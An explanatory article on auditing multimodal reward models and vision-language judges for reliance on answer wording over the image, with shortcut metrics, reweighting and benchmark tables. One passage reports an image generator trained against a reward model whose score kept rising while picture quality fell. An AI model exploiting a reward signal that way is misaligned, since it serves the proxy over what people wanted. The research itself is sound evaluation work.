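# Measuring whether a multimodal reward model decides from the image or from the text

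## What a multimodal reward model does with an image and a text

A multimodal reward model takes an image, a question about it and a candidate answer, and returns a score or a preference that stands in for a person's judgment of the answer. Most are vision-language models (neural networks that process pictures and text together) that developers have adapted for grading. Developers use the grades to shape how other models behave, so it matters what the grades depend on. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that some of these models grade largely from the wording of the answer, which can't be detected from the grades alone.

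In reinforcement learning, a model under training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to one question and the reward model picks one, with no retraining. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-5 choose among eight answers from the older GPT-4o on EMMA, a set of visual reasoning problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32% to 45%. Developers also use reward models to filter training data, keeping only the examples that score well.

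A flaw in a reward model passes into any model trained against it. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes training an image generator against a reward model fitted to about 5 million human votes. The reward kept climbing while the quality of the pictures soon leveled off and then fell. Training pushes a model toward anything that raises the score, including things no voter cared about, and this applies to answers about images as well as to generated images.

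### Scalar heads, judges and process reward models

The conventional design puts a scalar head on a vision-language model. Li, Wen and colleagues started from InternVL2-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that turns the last hidden state into one number. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a standard procedure in which each answer needs its own pass through the network.

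The head learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of an image v, a question q, a better answer a⁺ and a worse answer a⁻. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, which goes back to a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

L = −log σ( r(v, q, a⁺) − r(v, q, a⁻) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The quantity inside σ is the margin, the score of a⁺ minus the score of the other answer, and σ turns it into the probability that a person prefers a⁺. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. A margin of 1 gives a probability of 73% and a loss of 0.31, and a margin of −1, where the model scores the wrong answer higher, gives a loss of 1.31. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. The trained part can be tiny. In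 *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) kept a 2-billion-parameter model fixed and trained only a head of 2,048 numbers on one of its intermediate layers.

A judge is a general vision-language model, with no new layer, that is prompted to compare or score answers and gives its verdict as text. In the version *MSRL* (2026) formalizes, the model receives both answers and writes a label, A or B, sometimes after written reasoning. The prompt in *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) tells the judge to describe the images, list the checkable claims in each answer, compare the claims with its own description, and then give each answer a whole number from 1 to 10, with no ties. Judges tend to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, so evaluators vary the order. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) ran each pair five times in random order and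 took the majority verdict.

Process reward models score reasoning one step at a time. The model in *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) takes the image, the question and the steps so far, and returns the probability that the latest step is correct. A developer can use that probability to pick the next step during generation, or average the step scores to grade a finished solution. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses VisualProcessBench, a benchmark for testing such models that has 26,950 human step labels on 2,866 samples.

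In one pair from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, an image comes with the caption "two brown horses beside a red fence", and the worse answer changes only "red" to "blue". A scalar reward model might give the red-fence caption a 5 and the blue-fence caption a 4 (the scores are invented), a margin of 1 in favor of red. A judge would receive both captions in one prompt and write a whole-number score for each. If the caption were part of a longer solution, a process reward model would assign separate probabilities to the sentence about the horses and the sentence about the fence.

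### When text is enough, and when it is a shortcut

A multimodal reward model judges text answers. Both answers in a preference pair come with the same image and question, so only their wording can make their scores differ. A reward model that ignored text would score both answers equally in every pair and never prefer one. There is therefore no reason to aim for an even split between image and text, and a measurement that attributes 70% of a decision to text is not evidence of a fault.

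How much the image should matter varies from pair to pair. In the horse example, the image alone determines which answer is better. If two solutions to a geometry problem use the same reading of the diagram, but one calculates 6 times 7 as 48, the image doesn't help to choose between them. *Grounding the Score* (2026) makes this distinction for process reward models. It separates visual grounding errors, such as a misread value, from symbolic errors, such as an invalid deduction, and observes that standard models combine the two in one step score. Human labels also reflect the quality of the text itself. When both answers to a reasoning question were correct, the annotators of *VL-RewardBench* preferred the one with more complete and logical steps.

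A text-only shortcut is a pattern in the wording that predicts the label in the training data without the image but fails on other data. Li, Wen and colleagues give an example from POVID, a preference dataset in which the worse answers were made by inserting hallucinations into correct ones. The insertions often added descriptive details that the question had not asked for. A reward model trained on POVID could therefore learn to mark down unrequested description without comparing it with the image. Unlike an arithmetic error, which is a flaw in any dataset, an extra descriptive phrase signals a bad answer only in data built the way POVID was.

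The link between length and quality also varies by dataset. The longer answer is the better one in 31.5% of pairs in POVID and 67.8% in RLHF-V, a dataset with human corrections, so a preference for shorter answers helps on POVID but hurts on RLHF-V. When Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the test sets for length, reward models without access to the image lost only a little accuracy, so less obvious patterns in the wording remained.

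A sensible prior can be hard to tell from a fault. Red fences may be more common in captions than blue ones, so a reward model that leans toward red when the picture is dim is using a sensible prior. The same lean is a fault when the picture clearly shows a blue fence.

### What benchmark accuracy leaves open

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which the model's choice matches the human label. The benchmark Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 4,000 pairs, 1,000 for each of four tasks: generating images, editing them, writing text interleaved with images, and reasoning about images. Only the reasoning task resembles grading answers about a picture.

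| Judge | Average of four tasks (%) | Reasoning task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MJ1 (30 billion parameters, 3 billion active) | 77.0 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.9 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open weights) | 64.6 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 51.9 |

The MJ1 row is from March 2026, and the others are from the benchmark's release a few months earlier. Stronger general models have come out since, so the best judge available now is probably more accurate than any of these. The reasoning pairs where both answers are pure text are the closest match to the image-question-answer setting. GPT-5 reached 83.8% on those pairs. UnifiedReward, a reward model trained from the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 55.1%, hardly better than the 53.7% that Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached without that training.

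Hu and colleagues report that people score above 90%, but two filters widen the gap between people and judge models. For the three generation tasks, they discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference, about half of the initial set, and measured 95.6% agreement on the rest. They had also removed pairs that nine judge models found easy. The gap is likely to be smaller on unfiltered pairs. Judge models have still improved since the first version of the benchmark, *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), where the best scored 72% on easier material.

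These percentages don't show whether a judge chose from the image or from the text. Suppose the wording alone settles a share s of the pairs, and a judge with no access to the images guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2, or 77% when s is 0.54. A judge that inspects every image and makes scattered mistakes can also score 77%. Kumar and colleagues call the first case visual grounding failure, meaning that a judge's accuracy is above chance even though its scores barely depend on the image. Models that answer questions rather than grade answers have the same problem. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), after the researchers removed the images, Google's Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary free-form questions and scored exactly zero on a task designed to require images.

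A reward model can even reach high accuracy by relying on an irrelevant feature such as answer length. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that a 2-billion-parameter reward model scored 99.8% on the safety and bias category of the first Multimodal RewardBench, while an 8-billion-parameter one trained by nearly the same recipe scored 18.7%. The paper traces both scores to answer length, which the two reward heads had learned to weight in opposite directions. GPT-5, which scored 70.2% on reasoning, similarly favored answers that contained an image. When only one of the two answers had an image, GPT-5 agreed with the annotators 88.2% of the time if they preferred that answer and 38.9% of the time if they preferred the text-only one.

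Models with nearly equal overall scores can also behave differently. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* trained two heads on different subsets of the same edited captions. They scored about the same on the first benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%), but on *VL-RewardBench* one led by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations and the other by 6.6 points at judging reasoning. *Learning What Matters* (2026) compares trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on *VL-RewardBench*. Two of them, Skywork-VL-Reward and IXC-2.5-Reward, average 68.8% and 68.6% across categories, but Skywork leads by more than 14 points on hallucination and trails by more than 14 on general questions.

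A judge's accuracy can predict its usefulness. Hu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between a judge's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected in best-of-N. The heads in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* showed no such relation in either direction. The most likely reason is that Hu and colleagues' judges ranged from weak to very strong, while the heads were close in accuracy and differed mainly in what they rewarded. Models that rely on shortcuts to different degrees also differ in what they reward.

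### Attributions and behavioral tests

An auditor can use two kinds of measurement on a reward model. An attribution is a number for how much an input, or a whole modality, contributed to an output. It is meant to explain decisions the model has already made. The auditor can compute it for any pair without new labels and look for pairs on which the image counted for little. A behavioral test changes the input in a known way and checks whether the decision changes as it should. For example, if the auditor edits the photograph to make the fence blue, the preferred caption should switch. This test is more direct because it checks the choice itself against a right answer, but it covers only the changes someone thought to make and managed to make cleanly.

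An attribution may credit the image with a large influence even if the model is responding to brightness rather than to the relevant object, such as a fence. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) sorts judges' errors into failures to perceive what is in the image and reasoning that follows the answer's account of it, and a small image share is compatible with either. A large influence can also leave the choice unchanged. If editing the image cuts the preferred answer's margin from 4 to 1, the model still prefers the same answer.

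### Why the score and the margin need different attributions

An attribution also needs an output to explain, and for a scalar reward model there are two candidates, the score of one answer and the margin between two. They can give opposite results for the same model. To see why, write the score as a sum:

r(v, q, a) = f(v, q) + g(q, a) + h(v, q, a)

Here f is what the image and question contribute whatever the answer, g is what the question and answer contribute whatever the image, and h is the interaction term, the part that image and answer produce only together. Every scoring function has such a form, in fact many, because one could push everything into h. Averages pin it down. Choose a set of images and a set of answers, let f be the mean score of an image over the answers, let g be the mean score of an answer over the images minus the overall mean, and let h be the remainder. Now subtract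 the score of answer a₂ from that of a₁:

margin = [g(q, a₁) − g(q, a₂)] + [h(v, q, a₁) − h(v, q, a₂)]

The term f is the same in both scores and cancels. The image v remains only in h, so it can affect the choice only through h.

Take the horses again, with two imaginary reward models that agree on the original photograph.

| Photograph | Score, "red fence" | Score, "blue fence" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
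| Original, fence is red (both models) | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Edited, fence is blue (model A) | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Edited, fence is blue (model B) | 2 | 3 | −1 |

In model A, both scores drop by 3 and the model still chooses the same caption, which is now wrong. The mean score over the two photographs and two captions is 3. The photograph moves a score up or down from that mean by 1.5, the caption moves it by 0.5, and h is always zero. Attributing A's scores would therefore show the image to be three times as influential as the caption, while attributing its margin would show the image to have no influence. In model B, the caption has no effect of its own, h always has a magnitude of 0.5, and the whole margin comes from the match between caption and photograph.

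Bradley-Terry training makes the score even less reliable to explain. The loss depends only on the margins between scores, so adding any amount to all the scores for a given image and question leaves it unchanged, and the preference data cannot determine f. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* concludes that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts or training checkpoints. Two reward models could make the same choice on every pair and still receive different image attributions for their scores.

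Which output to explain depends on how the reward model is used. Best-of-N selection compares answers to one question about one image, so f drops out. It also drops out in reinforcement learning methods that compare each answer's reward with the mean reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. But if data is filtered with a fixed cutoff of 3, model A would keep both captions of the original photograph, including the false one, and discard both captions of the edited photograph, including the true one. In this case f determines which captions are kept, so the score is the right output to attribute.

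A judge that receives both answers in one prompt compares them directly, which avoids most of this problem. It can still favor the first or second position by an amount that varies with the image. Running the pair in both orders and averaging the margins removes this bias, just as subtraction removes f.

The interaction term h belongs to neither modality. Model B's choice can't be credited to the image alone, since without the captions there is nothing to choose between, and it can't be credited to the captions alone either. Any method that reports one percentage for image and another for text still has to assign h somewhere. Shapley values, for instance, split it equally, so the image gets half the credit for model B's margin on the original photograph, even though changing the fence's color reverses the decision.

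## Removing the image, at test time and in training

The most direct way to test whether a reward model needs the image is to remove it and count how many preference pairs the model still gets right. Li and colleagues did this to their own reward models in *The Devil Is in the Details*, and accuracy on familiar data fell by an average of only 2.8 percentage points. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found similarly small losses for general judges in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. Some of these models probably barely use the image, but a small loss can also mean that changed verdicts canceled each other out, or that the test pairs never needed the image.

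### Three ways to take the image away

An auditor runs the finished model on a set of preference pairs twice, once normally and once with only the question and answers, and compares the two accuracies. If the model still prefers "two brown horses beside a red fence" to the same answer with a blue fence when the photograph is removed, it must be choosing from the wording. The test takes one extra run and needs no access to the model's weights or training data, so it also works on commercial judges. If the model was trained with an image in every example, however, accuracy may fall because the input is unfamiliar as well as because information is missing, and using a blank image has the same problem.

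Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, avoided blank inputs by shuffling. They kept the text of each test example and gave the model an image borrowed at random from another example in the same test set. The perceptual score is the accuracy this costs:

P = (1/Z) × mean over examples of [accuracy with its own image − average accuracy with borrowed images]

The score uses five borrowed images per example. Dividing by Z makes scores comparable, and Z has two proposed versions. One is 1 minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which adjusts for how easy the task is. The other is the model's own accuracy, which stops a strong model from getting a higher score just for being strong. For example, LXMERT, an early vision-language model, correctly answered 69.0% of the questions in a large photograph dataset with the original images and 36.5% with borrowed ones,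 a difference of 32.5 points. The most common answer is right 31.4% of the time, so the first divisor gives a score of 32.5/68.6, or 47%. The second gives 32.5/69.0, also 47%. A score can be negative if the images mislead the model.

One of their tests is close to reward modeling. SocialIQ is a dataset of videos, questions and candidate answers, and the model has to classify each answer as correct or incorrect. Shuffling the videos lowered the best model's accuracy only from 67.4% to 64.4%. A classifier trained on the answers alone reached 68.7%, higher than the best model with the videos, questions and answers. An off-the-shelf sentiment classifier not trained on SocialIQ reached 66.7%, because the correct answers tended to be cheerful and the wrong ones gloomy. This text-only shortcut was found four years before Li and colleagues described such shortcuts in reward models.

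Shuffling also has problems. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that a borrowed image from an example with the same label affects the model differently from one with another label, and that the two effects can cancel out when averaged. The score also depends on how closely images and texts are related in the dataset. With preference pairs, a borrowed photograph might show another red fence, but more often it would show a kitchen or a street, so neither caption would fit and there would be no right verdict. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, still prefer shuffling because blank images are unnatural and models respond to them unpredictably. But a question about horses paired with a photograph of a kitchen is unnatural too, so neither substitute is neutral. GroundJudge, an audit of judges, tries both.

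The third method is to train a second reward model on the same preference pairs without the images. Its accuracy measures how well the text alone predicts the labels. This mainly describes the dataset, because the ordinary reward model may not have learned the same patterns. The method also requires the training data and a second training run, so most outside auditors can't use it.

### Reward models that lose almost nothing

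Li and colleagues combined the first and third methods. They built their reward models from InternVL2-8B with a scalar head and kept the image encoder fixed during training. They used three preference datasets made in different ways. VLFeedback has 79,258 training instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-4V labeled the answers. POVID, with its inserted hallucinations, has 16,336 training instructions, and RLHF-V, with its human corrections, has 5,265. The training and test portions share no images. For each dataset, they trained one model with images and one without, then tested both models with and without images.

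| Training | Testing | VLFeedback (%) | POVID (%) | RLHF-V (%) | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| Without images | With images | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| With images | Without images | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

A reward model that never received an image scored only 1.2 points lower on average than the ordinary one, so the wording alone predicts nearly all the labels that the ordinary model gets right. The bottom row shows that the ordinary model did learn those wording patterns, because it still chose the better answer in 98.8% of POVID pairs when tested without images. The POVID and RLHF-V test sets cover only 400 instructions each, so differences of about a point between rows may be chance.

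The bottom row doesn't prove that the model ignored the image when it had one. A model can learn to make the same choice from either the image or the wording, and keep working when it loses one of them. On familiar data, both usually lead to the right answer, so removing the image can't show which one the model normally uses, but testing it on pairs with misleading wording can.

Li and colleagues looked for such pairs by testing each model on the two datasets it had not trained on. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on familiar data and 68.1% on unfamiliar data. The model trained on POVID, which was perfect on POVID, scored 60.0% on VLFeedback and 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly below chance. The amount of training data doesn't explain the drop. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on unfamiliar data, close to the 79.3% from the full dataset. The POVID model trained on more than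 five times as many instructions as that smaller VLFeedback model and averaged 53.9%.

### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

A reward model can do badly on unfamiliar data for many reasons, such as different annotators or different kinds of question. To isolate the part due to wording, Li and colleagues defined Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD). They start with the text-only model that they trained on the same data and from the same initial weights as the ordinary one. They run it on an unfamiliar test set and divide the pairs into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. Then they measure the ordinary model's accuracy on each group:

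SFD = accuracy where the text-only model is right − accuracy where the text-only model is wrong

Suppose the text-only model is right on 240 of 400 pairs, and the ordinary model is right on 216 of those 240 (90%) and 80 of the other 160 (50%). The ordinary model's SFD is then 90 − 50 = 40 points, although its overall accuracy is 74%. SFD would be 0 if the two models' errors were unrelated, and 100 if the ordinary model always made the same choices as the text-only one.

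Across the six combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. So the ordinary models tended to fail on the same pairs as models trained without images, even though they had the image available. This is stronger evidence than the small drop on familiar data, because using the image could have corrected the choice, but the models often still chose wrongly.

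SFD still reflects more than shortcut use. Both models will miss a mislabeled pair, and both will rightly agree on a pair that depends on arithmetic in the answers. The realistic maximum is also below 100, since even two text-only models trained from different random seeds would disagree on some pairs. SFD measured between two such models would be a better reference point than 100 for judging how close an average of 39.5 is to complete reliance on the wording.

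In POVID, the models relied partly on the unrequested descriptions that came in with the inserted hallucinations. Li and colleagues slightly reworded both answers in a POVID example and found that the ordinary model and the text-only model both stopped preferring the correct one. This single constructed case illustrates the shortcut but doesn't show how common it is. Answer length explains only a small part of the shortcut, since the text-only models did almost as well on the test sets balanced for length. Nobody has listed the patterns that account for the rest.

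They also suggest that training favors these patterns because cues in the wording are easier to learn than the large amount of fine detail in an image. If so, giving the model more detail by cutting each image into more tiles should help. This did improve accuracy on unfamiliar data for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V, but SFD hardly changed when the maximum rose from 6 tiles to 12.

### Training against the shortcut

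Li and colleagues also use the text-only model to correct the training. They train two copies of the reward model side by side, one with images and one without. For each preference pair they compute a Shortcut-Failure Coefficient (SFC) from the two copies' Bradley-Terry losses:

SFC = L_text / (L + L_text)

L is the loss of the copy with images, and L_text is the loss of the copy without. The copy with images then trains on the average of SFC × L instead of the average of L. This gives less weight to pairs that are easy to judge from the text alone and more weight to pairs that the text-only copy gets wrong. The coefficient acts only as a weight, so neither copy can lower its loss by manipulating it. The text-only copy is no longer needed after training, so the finished reward model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

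For example, if the copy with images has a margin of 1 on each of two pairs, its loss on each is 0.313. On the first pair, the text-only copy has a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127, so the weight is 0.127 / (0.313 + 0.127), or 0.29. On the second, the text-only copy scores the wrong answer higher by 1 and has a loss of 1.313, so the weight is 0.81, and this pair has almost three times the influence of the first.

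SFC can also be interpreted in terms of information. Reading the text leaves some uncertainty about the label. Let ρ be the share of that uncertainty that the image removes. If each copy's loss approximates the uncertainty that remains given its inputs, SFC is about 1/(2 − ρ), which is 0.5 when the image removes none of the uncertainty and 1 when it removes all of it. SFC for a single pair can fall below 0.5, as in the example, when the text-only copy happens to have a lower loss than the full one.

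With this weighting, average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. This small drop would be expected if the models had given up a shortcut that works on familiar data. SFD fell in all six combinations. Smaller versions of InternVL2 improved less on unfamiliar data, gaining 6.4 points with 2 billion parameters and 6.8 with 4 billion, compared with 10.4 with 8 billion.

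Li and colleagues then used the reward models for best-of-64 selection among answers from InternVL2-8B, and GPT-4o graded the selected answers. The benchmarks were MM-Vet (general visual skills), LLaVA-Bench (helpfulness and reasoning), and MMHal-V (hallucination). Higher scores are better on all three.

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
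| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Reweighting helped in all nine comparisons. Selecting with a standard reward model sometimes gave worse answers than not selecting at all. This happened with the RLHF-V model on MM-Vet and with the POVID model on LLaVA-Bench, although both models had scored at least 87% on familiar data.

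The method can only emphasize pairs on which the shortcut fails, and some datasets contain hardly any. On POVID, for example, the text-only model was right 99.5% of the time.

### Judges and the Image Reliance Score

General models prompted as judges don't need training on a preference dataset, so they have less chance to learn its quirks. Zou and colleagues tested whether these judges use the image more. Their Image Reliance Score is a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. They measured it on the benchmarks *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (7,756 pairs from 14 datasets) and *VL-RewardBench* (1,247 harder pairs), after correcting labels they considered wrong.

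| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, without image (%) | With (%) | Score | VL-RewardBench, without image (%) | With (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 | 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 | 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.94 | 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 | 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 62.46 | 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 | 59.46 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 | 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 | 44.76 | 2.13 |
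| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 | 58.95 | −1.01 | 46.31 | 48.83 | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 | 65.35 | −0.13 | 54.13 | 56.01 | 1.88 |

No score is much above 4 points, and two judges did slightly better on *MLLM-as-a-Judge* without the image. Zou and colleagues conclude that judges are "nearly blind to images". All six models are at least a generation old, so the scores may not apply to current judges.

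Zou and colleagues attribute this to informativeness bias, a tendency to prefer the answer with more explanation, facts or examples, even if the image contradicts it. In one example, the question is what a park is called. One answer correctly says that the name isn't visible. The other gives a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the image gave no name. Zou and colleagues show several such cases but don't count how often they occur.

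To measure informativeness bias, they gave GPT-4o the question and both answers without the image, and asked which answer was more informative. Its choices matched those of human annotators in 91% of a sample from one benchmark and 94% of a sample from the other. They then split the pairs into informativeness-driven pairs, where people prefer the more informative answer, and correctness-driven pairs, where people prefer the less informative answer, presumably because the more informative one contains a mistake. Informativeness bias is a judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second.

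On *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4o scored 85.3% on informativeness-driven pairs and 26.3% on correctness-driven pairs, a bias of 59 points. The bias was 52.9 points for Llama 3.2 Vision, 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 29.5 for Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, the least biased model Zou and colleagues tested. Overall accuracy on the benchmark obscures this problem because only 32% of the pairs are correctness-driven. When Zou and colleagues balanced the two groups, accuracy fell to about 55%, not far above guessing. For GPT-4o, this follows from the two scores above, which average 55.8%.

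Length accounts for some of the bias, since informative answers tend to be longer. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition until the two answers were within five words of each other. GPT-4o's bias as a judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points on *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, and Gemini's from 40.6 to 33.7. The remaining bias can't come from length, though padding also makes an answer tedious to read, which could itself make a judge less likely to choose it.

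Wrong labels can inflate the measured bias even for a perfect judge. Suppose people truly prefer the more informative answer in 75 of 100 pairs, the other 25 are correctness-driven, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. On average, the group labeled correctness-driven will then have 30 pairs, 7.5 of them mislabeled, and the other group will have 70, with 2.5 mislabeled. A perfect judge would score 75% on the first group and 96% on the second, an apparent bias of 21 points. Zou and colleagues corrected labels by hand, so the inflation in their data should be smaller, and it could not produce 59 points even without the corrections. But label errors make a bias of 20 or 30 points weaker evidence than it seems.

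GPT-4o's bias may also affect the best-of-64 results, because GPT-4o graded the answers that the reward models selected. Grading one answer differs from comparing two, but a grader that rewards detail over accuracy might still give a high score to an answer the image contradicts. The accuracy gains on unfamiliar preference data don't depend on GPT-4o's grades, so they are stronger evidence for reweighting.

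Zou and colleagues propose a remedy, BIRCH, in which the judge first corrects both answers against the image and merges them into a reference, then compares the original answers with that reference. BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy on *MLLM-as-a-Judge* from 66.5% to 75.8%.

### What a small drop can hide

Informativeness bias is good evidence that these judges give the image too little weight. The small drop in accuracy is much weaker evidence. Suppose that removing the image turns 20 of a judge's 100 verdicts from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 2 points, but 38 verdicts change. The image affects more than a third of this judge's verdicts, but the judge uses it badly.

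A small drop in accuracy can hide more changed verdicts when the judge is less accurate. With only two answers to choose from, two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so every changed verdict involves an error either with the image or without it. The share of changed verdicts therefore can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. On *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4o was wrong on 33.55% of pairs with the image and 34.54% without it, so anywhere from 1% to 68% of its verdicts could have changed.

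Removing the image could have changed fewer choices for the reward models of Li and colleagues. The POVID model's error rate was 0% with images and 1.2% without, so only about 1.2% of its choices changed. For the VLFeedback and RLHF-V models, at most about 30% and 29% of choices changed. It is therefore much safer to say that the POVID model could do without the image than to say this of GPT-4o. Even so, the POVID model's score margins may have shrunk a good deal without changing sign.

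Zou and colleagues' results contain a sign that changes do cancel. They report that the Image Reliance Score is higher on correctness-driven pairs than on informativeness-driven pairs, for every judge and both benchmarks. They also report that informativeness bias is greater without the image, by up to 18.6 points. These are really one finding, because the two differences are equal by definition:

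bias without image − bias with image = reliance on correctness-driven pairs − reliance on informativeness-driven pairs

Suppose 32% of a benchmark's pairs are correctness-driven, a judge's overall score is 3 points, and the gap between correctness-driven pairs and the others is 18.6 points. The image must then raise accuracy by 15.6 points on correctness-driven pairs and lower it by 3 points on the others. At least 7% of verdicts would depend on the image, more than twice what the overall score suggests. Judges therefore use the image more where it matters most, but an overall average hides this.

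Counting changed verdicts would be better than subtracting accuracies, and the count itself requires no extra runs. But it needs a baseline, because many judges give different verdicts when they see the same pair twice. An auditor should therefore run the unaltered pairs a second time and compare the two rates of change. Changed verdicts also make small drops in accuracy hard to measure. If 38 of 100 verdicts change, and each is equally likely to change in either direction, accuracy will typically shift by about 6 points (the square root of 38) by chance, so a 2-point drop can't be distinguished from no drop.

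### How the test set affects the drop

If the wording settles most of the test pairs, even a judge that examines every image will lose little accuracy when the images are removed. Madaan and colleagues measured how widely test sets differ in this respect. They ran three sizes of an open model, Cambrian-1, on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks of questions about images, under four conditions: the normal pairing, a borrowed image, a borrowed question, and both borrowed. They took the majority vote of the three models, which made the result depend less on any one of them. The last condition gives the score expected by chance.

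When given the right question with the wrong image, the models beat chance by 35 points on AI2D (science diagrams), 26 on GQA (meant to test reasoning about photographs), and 11 on MMMU (college exam questions). Only four of the 23 benchmarks required both the image and the question. One of them, POPE, asks whether particular objects are present, and includes both questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no about the same images. Neither the image nor the question is enough to determine the answer, and models of every size and type scored near chance when either was wrong.

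Many of the other benchmarks could be partly solved from the image without the right question. On MMBench, models given the right image and the wrong question beat chance by 41 points, because they could pick the option that best matched the picture. A benchmark's average can also hide differences between types of question. On questions about photographs from the COCO dataset, the text-only score was barely above chance overall but substantially above chance for questions about the relative positions of objects.

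The drop is far larger on questions written to need the image than anywhere in Zou and colleagues' table. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions about them, in one version from the image alone. Without the images, six open models scored between 1% and 9%, a loss of 16 to 45 points. Part of the difference comes from the format, because a model that answers a question by saying it can't see an image is wrong, whereas a judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing.

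A correction for guessing makes such results easier to compare. *Same Reward, Different Skills* defines chance-corrected blind retention as the share of a model's advantage over guessing that survives without the image:

ρ_blind = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

The correction can change the results substantially. Models kept 83% of their raw accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams. After the correction, these figures fall to 27% and 66%, so BLINK depends on the image much more than MathVerse does.

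Applying the same formula to the judges' results, with chance at 50%, changes how to interpret them. On *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4o kept 94% of its advantage over guessing, which fits the description "nearly blind". On *VL-RewardBench* it kept 71%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 Vision kept less than 60%. Only the pairs differed between the two test sets. *VL-RewardBench* consists of pairs that several smaller models got wrong, and it includes many questions about hallucination, so it is not surprising that the image matters more there. An Image Reliance Score therefore depends on both the judge and the test set, so scores from different test sets can't be used to rank judges.

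### Reward models that neglect the prompt

Reward models for image generation have the reverse problem. They compare two images made from the same prompt, so any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the margin, while any part that depends only on the image remains. A reward model can do well on such pairs by learning which pictures people find attractive, without checking whether they match the prompt.

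*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds the image fixed and compares a correct description with an incorrect one, so the image's own appeal cancels out and the model has to match the text to the image. Three widely used reward models, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, scored between 49% and 52% on two tests of the relative positions of objects, where guessing gives 50%. They scored between 54% and 57% on Winoground, which swaps the roles of things in a sentence.

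These models use the prompt at least partly. ImageReward scored 96% when the wrong description added something that wasn't in the picture, and 88% when it replaced one thing with another. Most of the models' mistakes involve arrangement and number. None of these tests removes the prompt or swaps it at random, so none gives a figure directly comparable to the Image Reliance Score.

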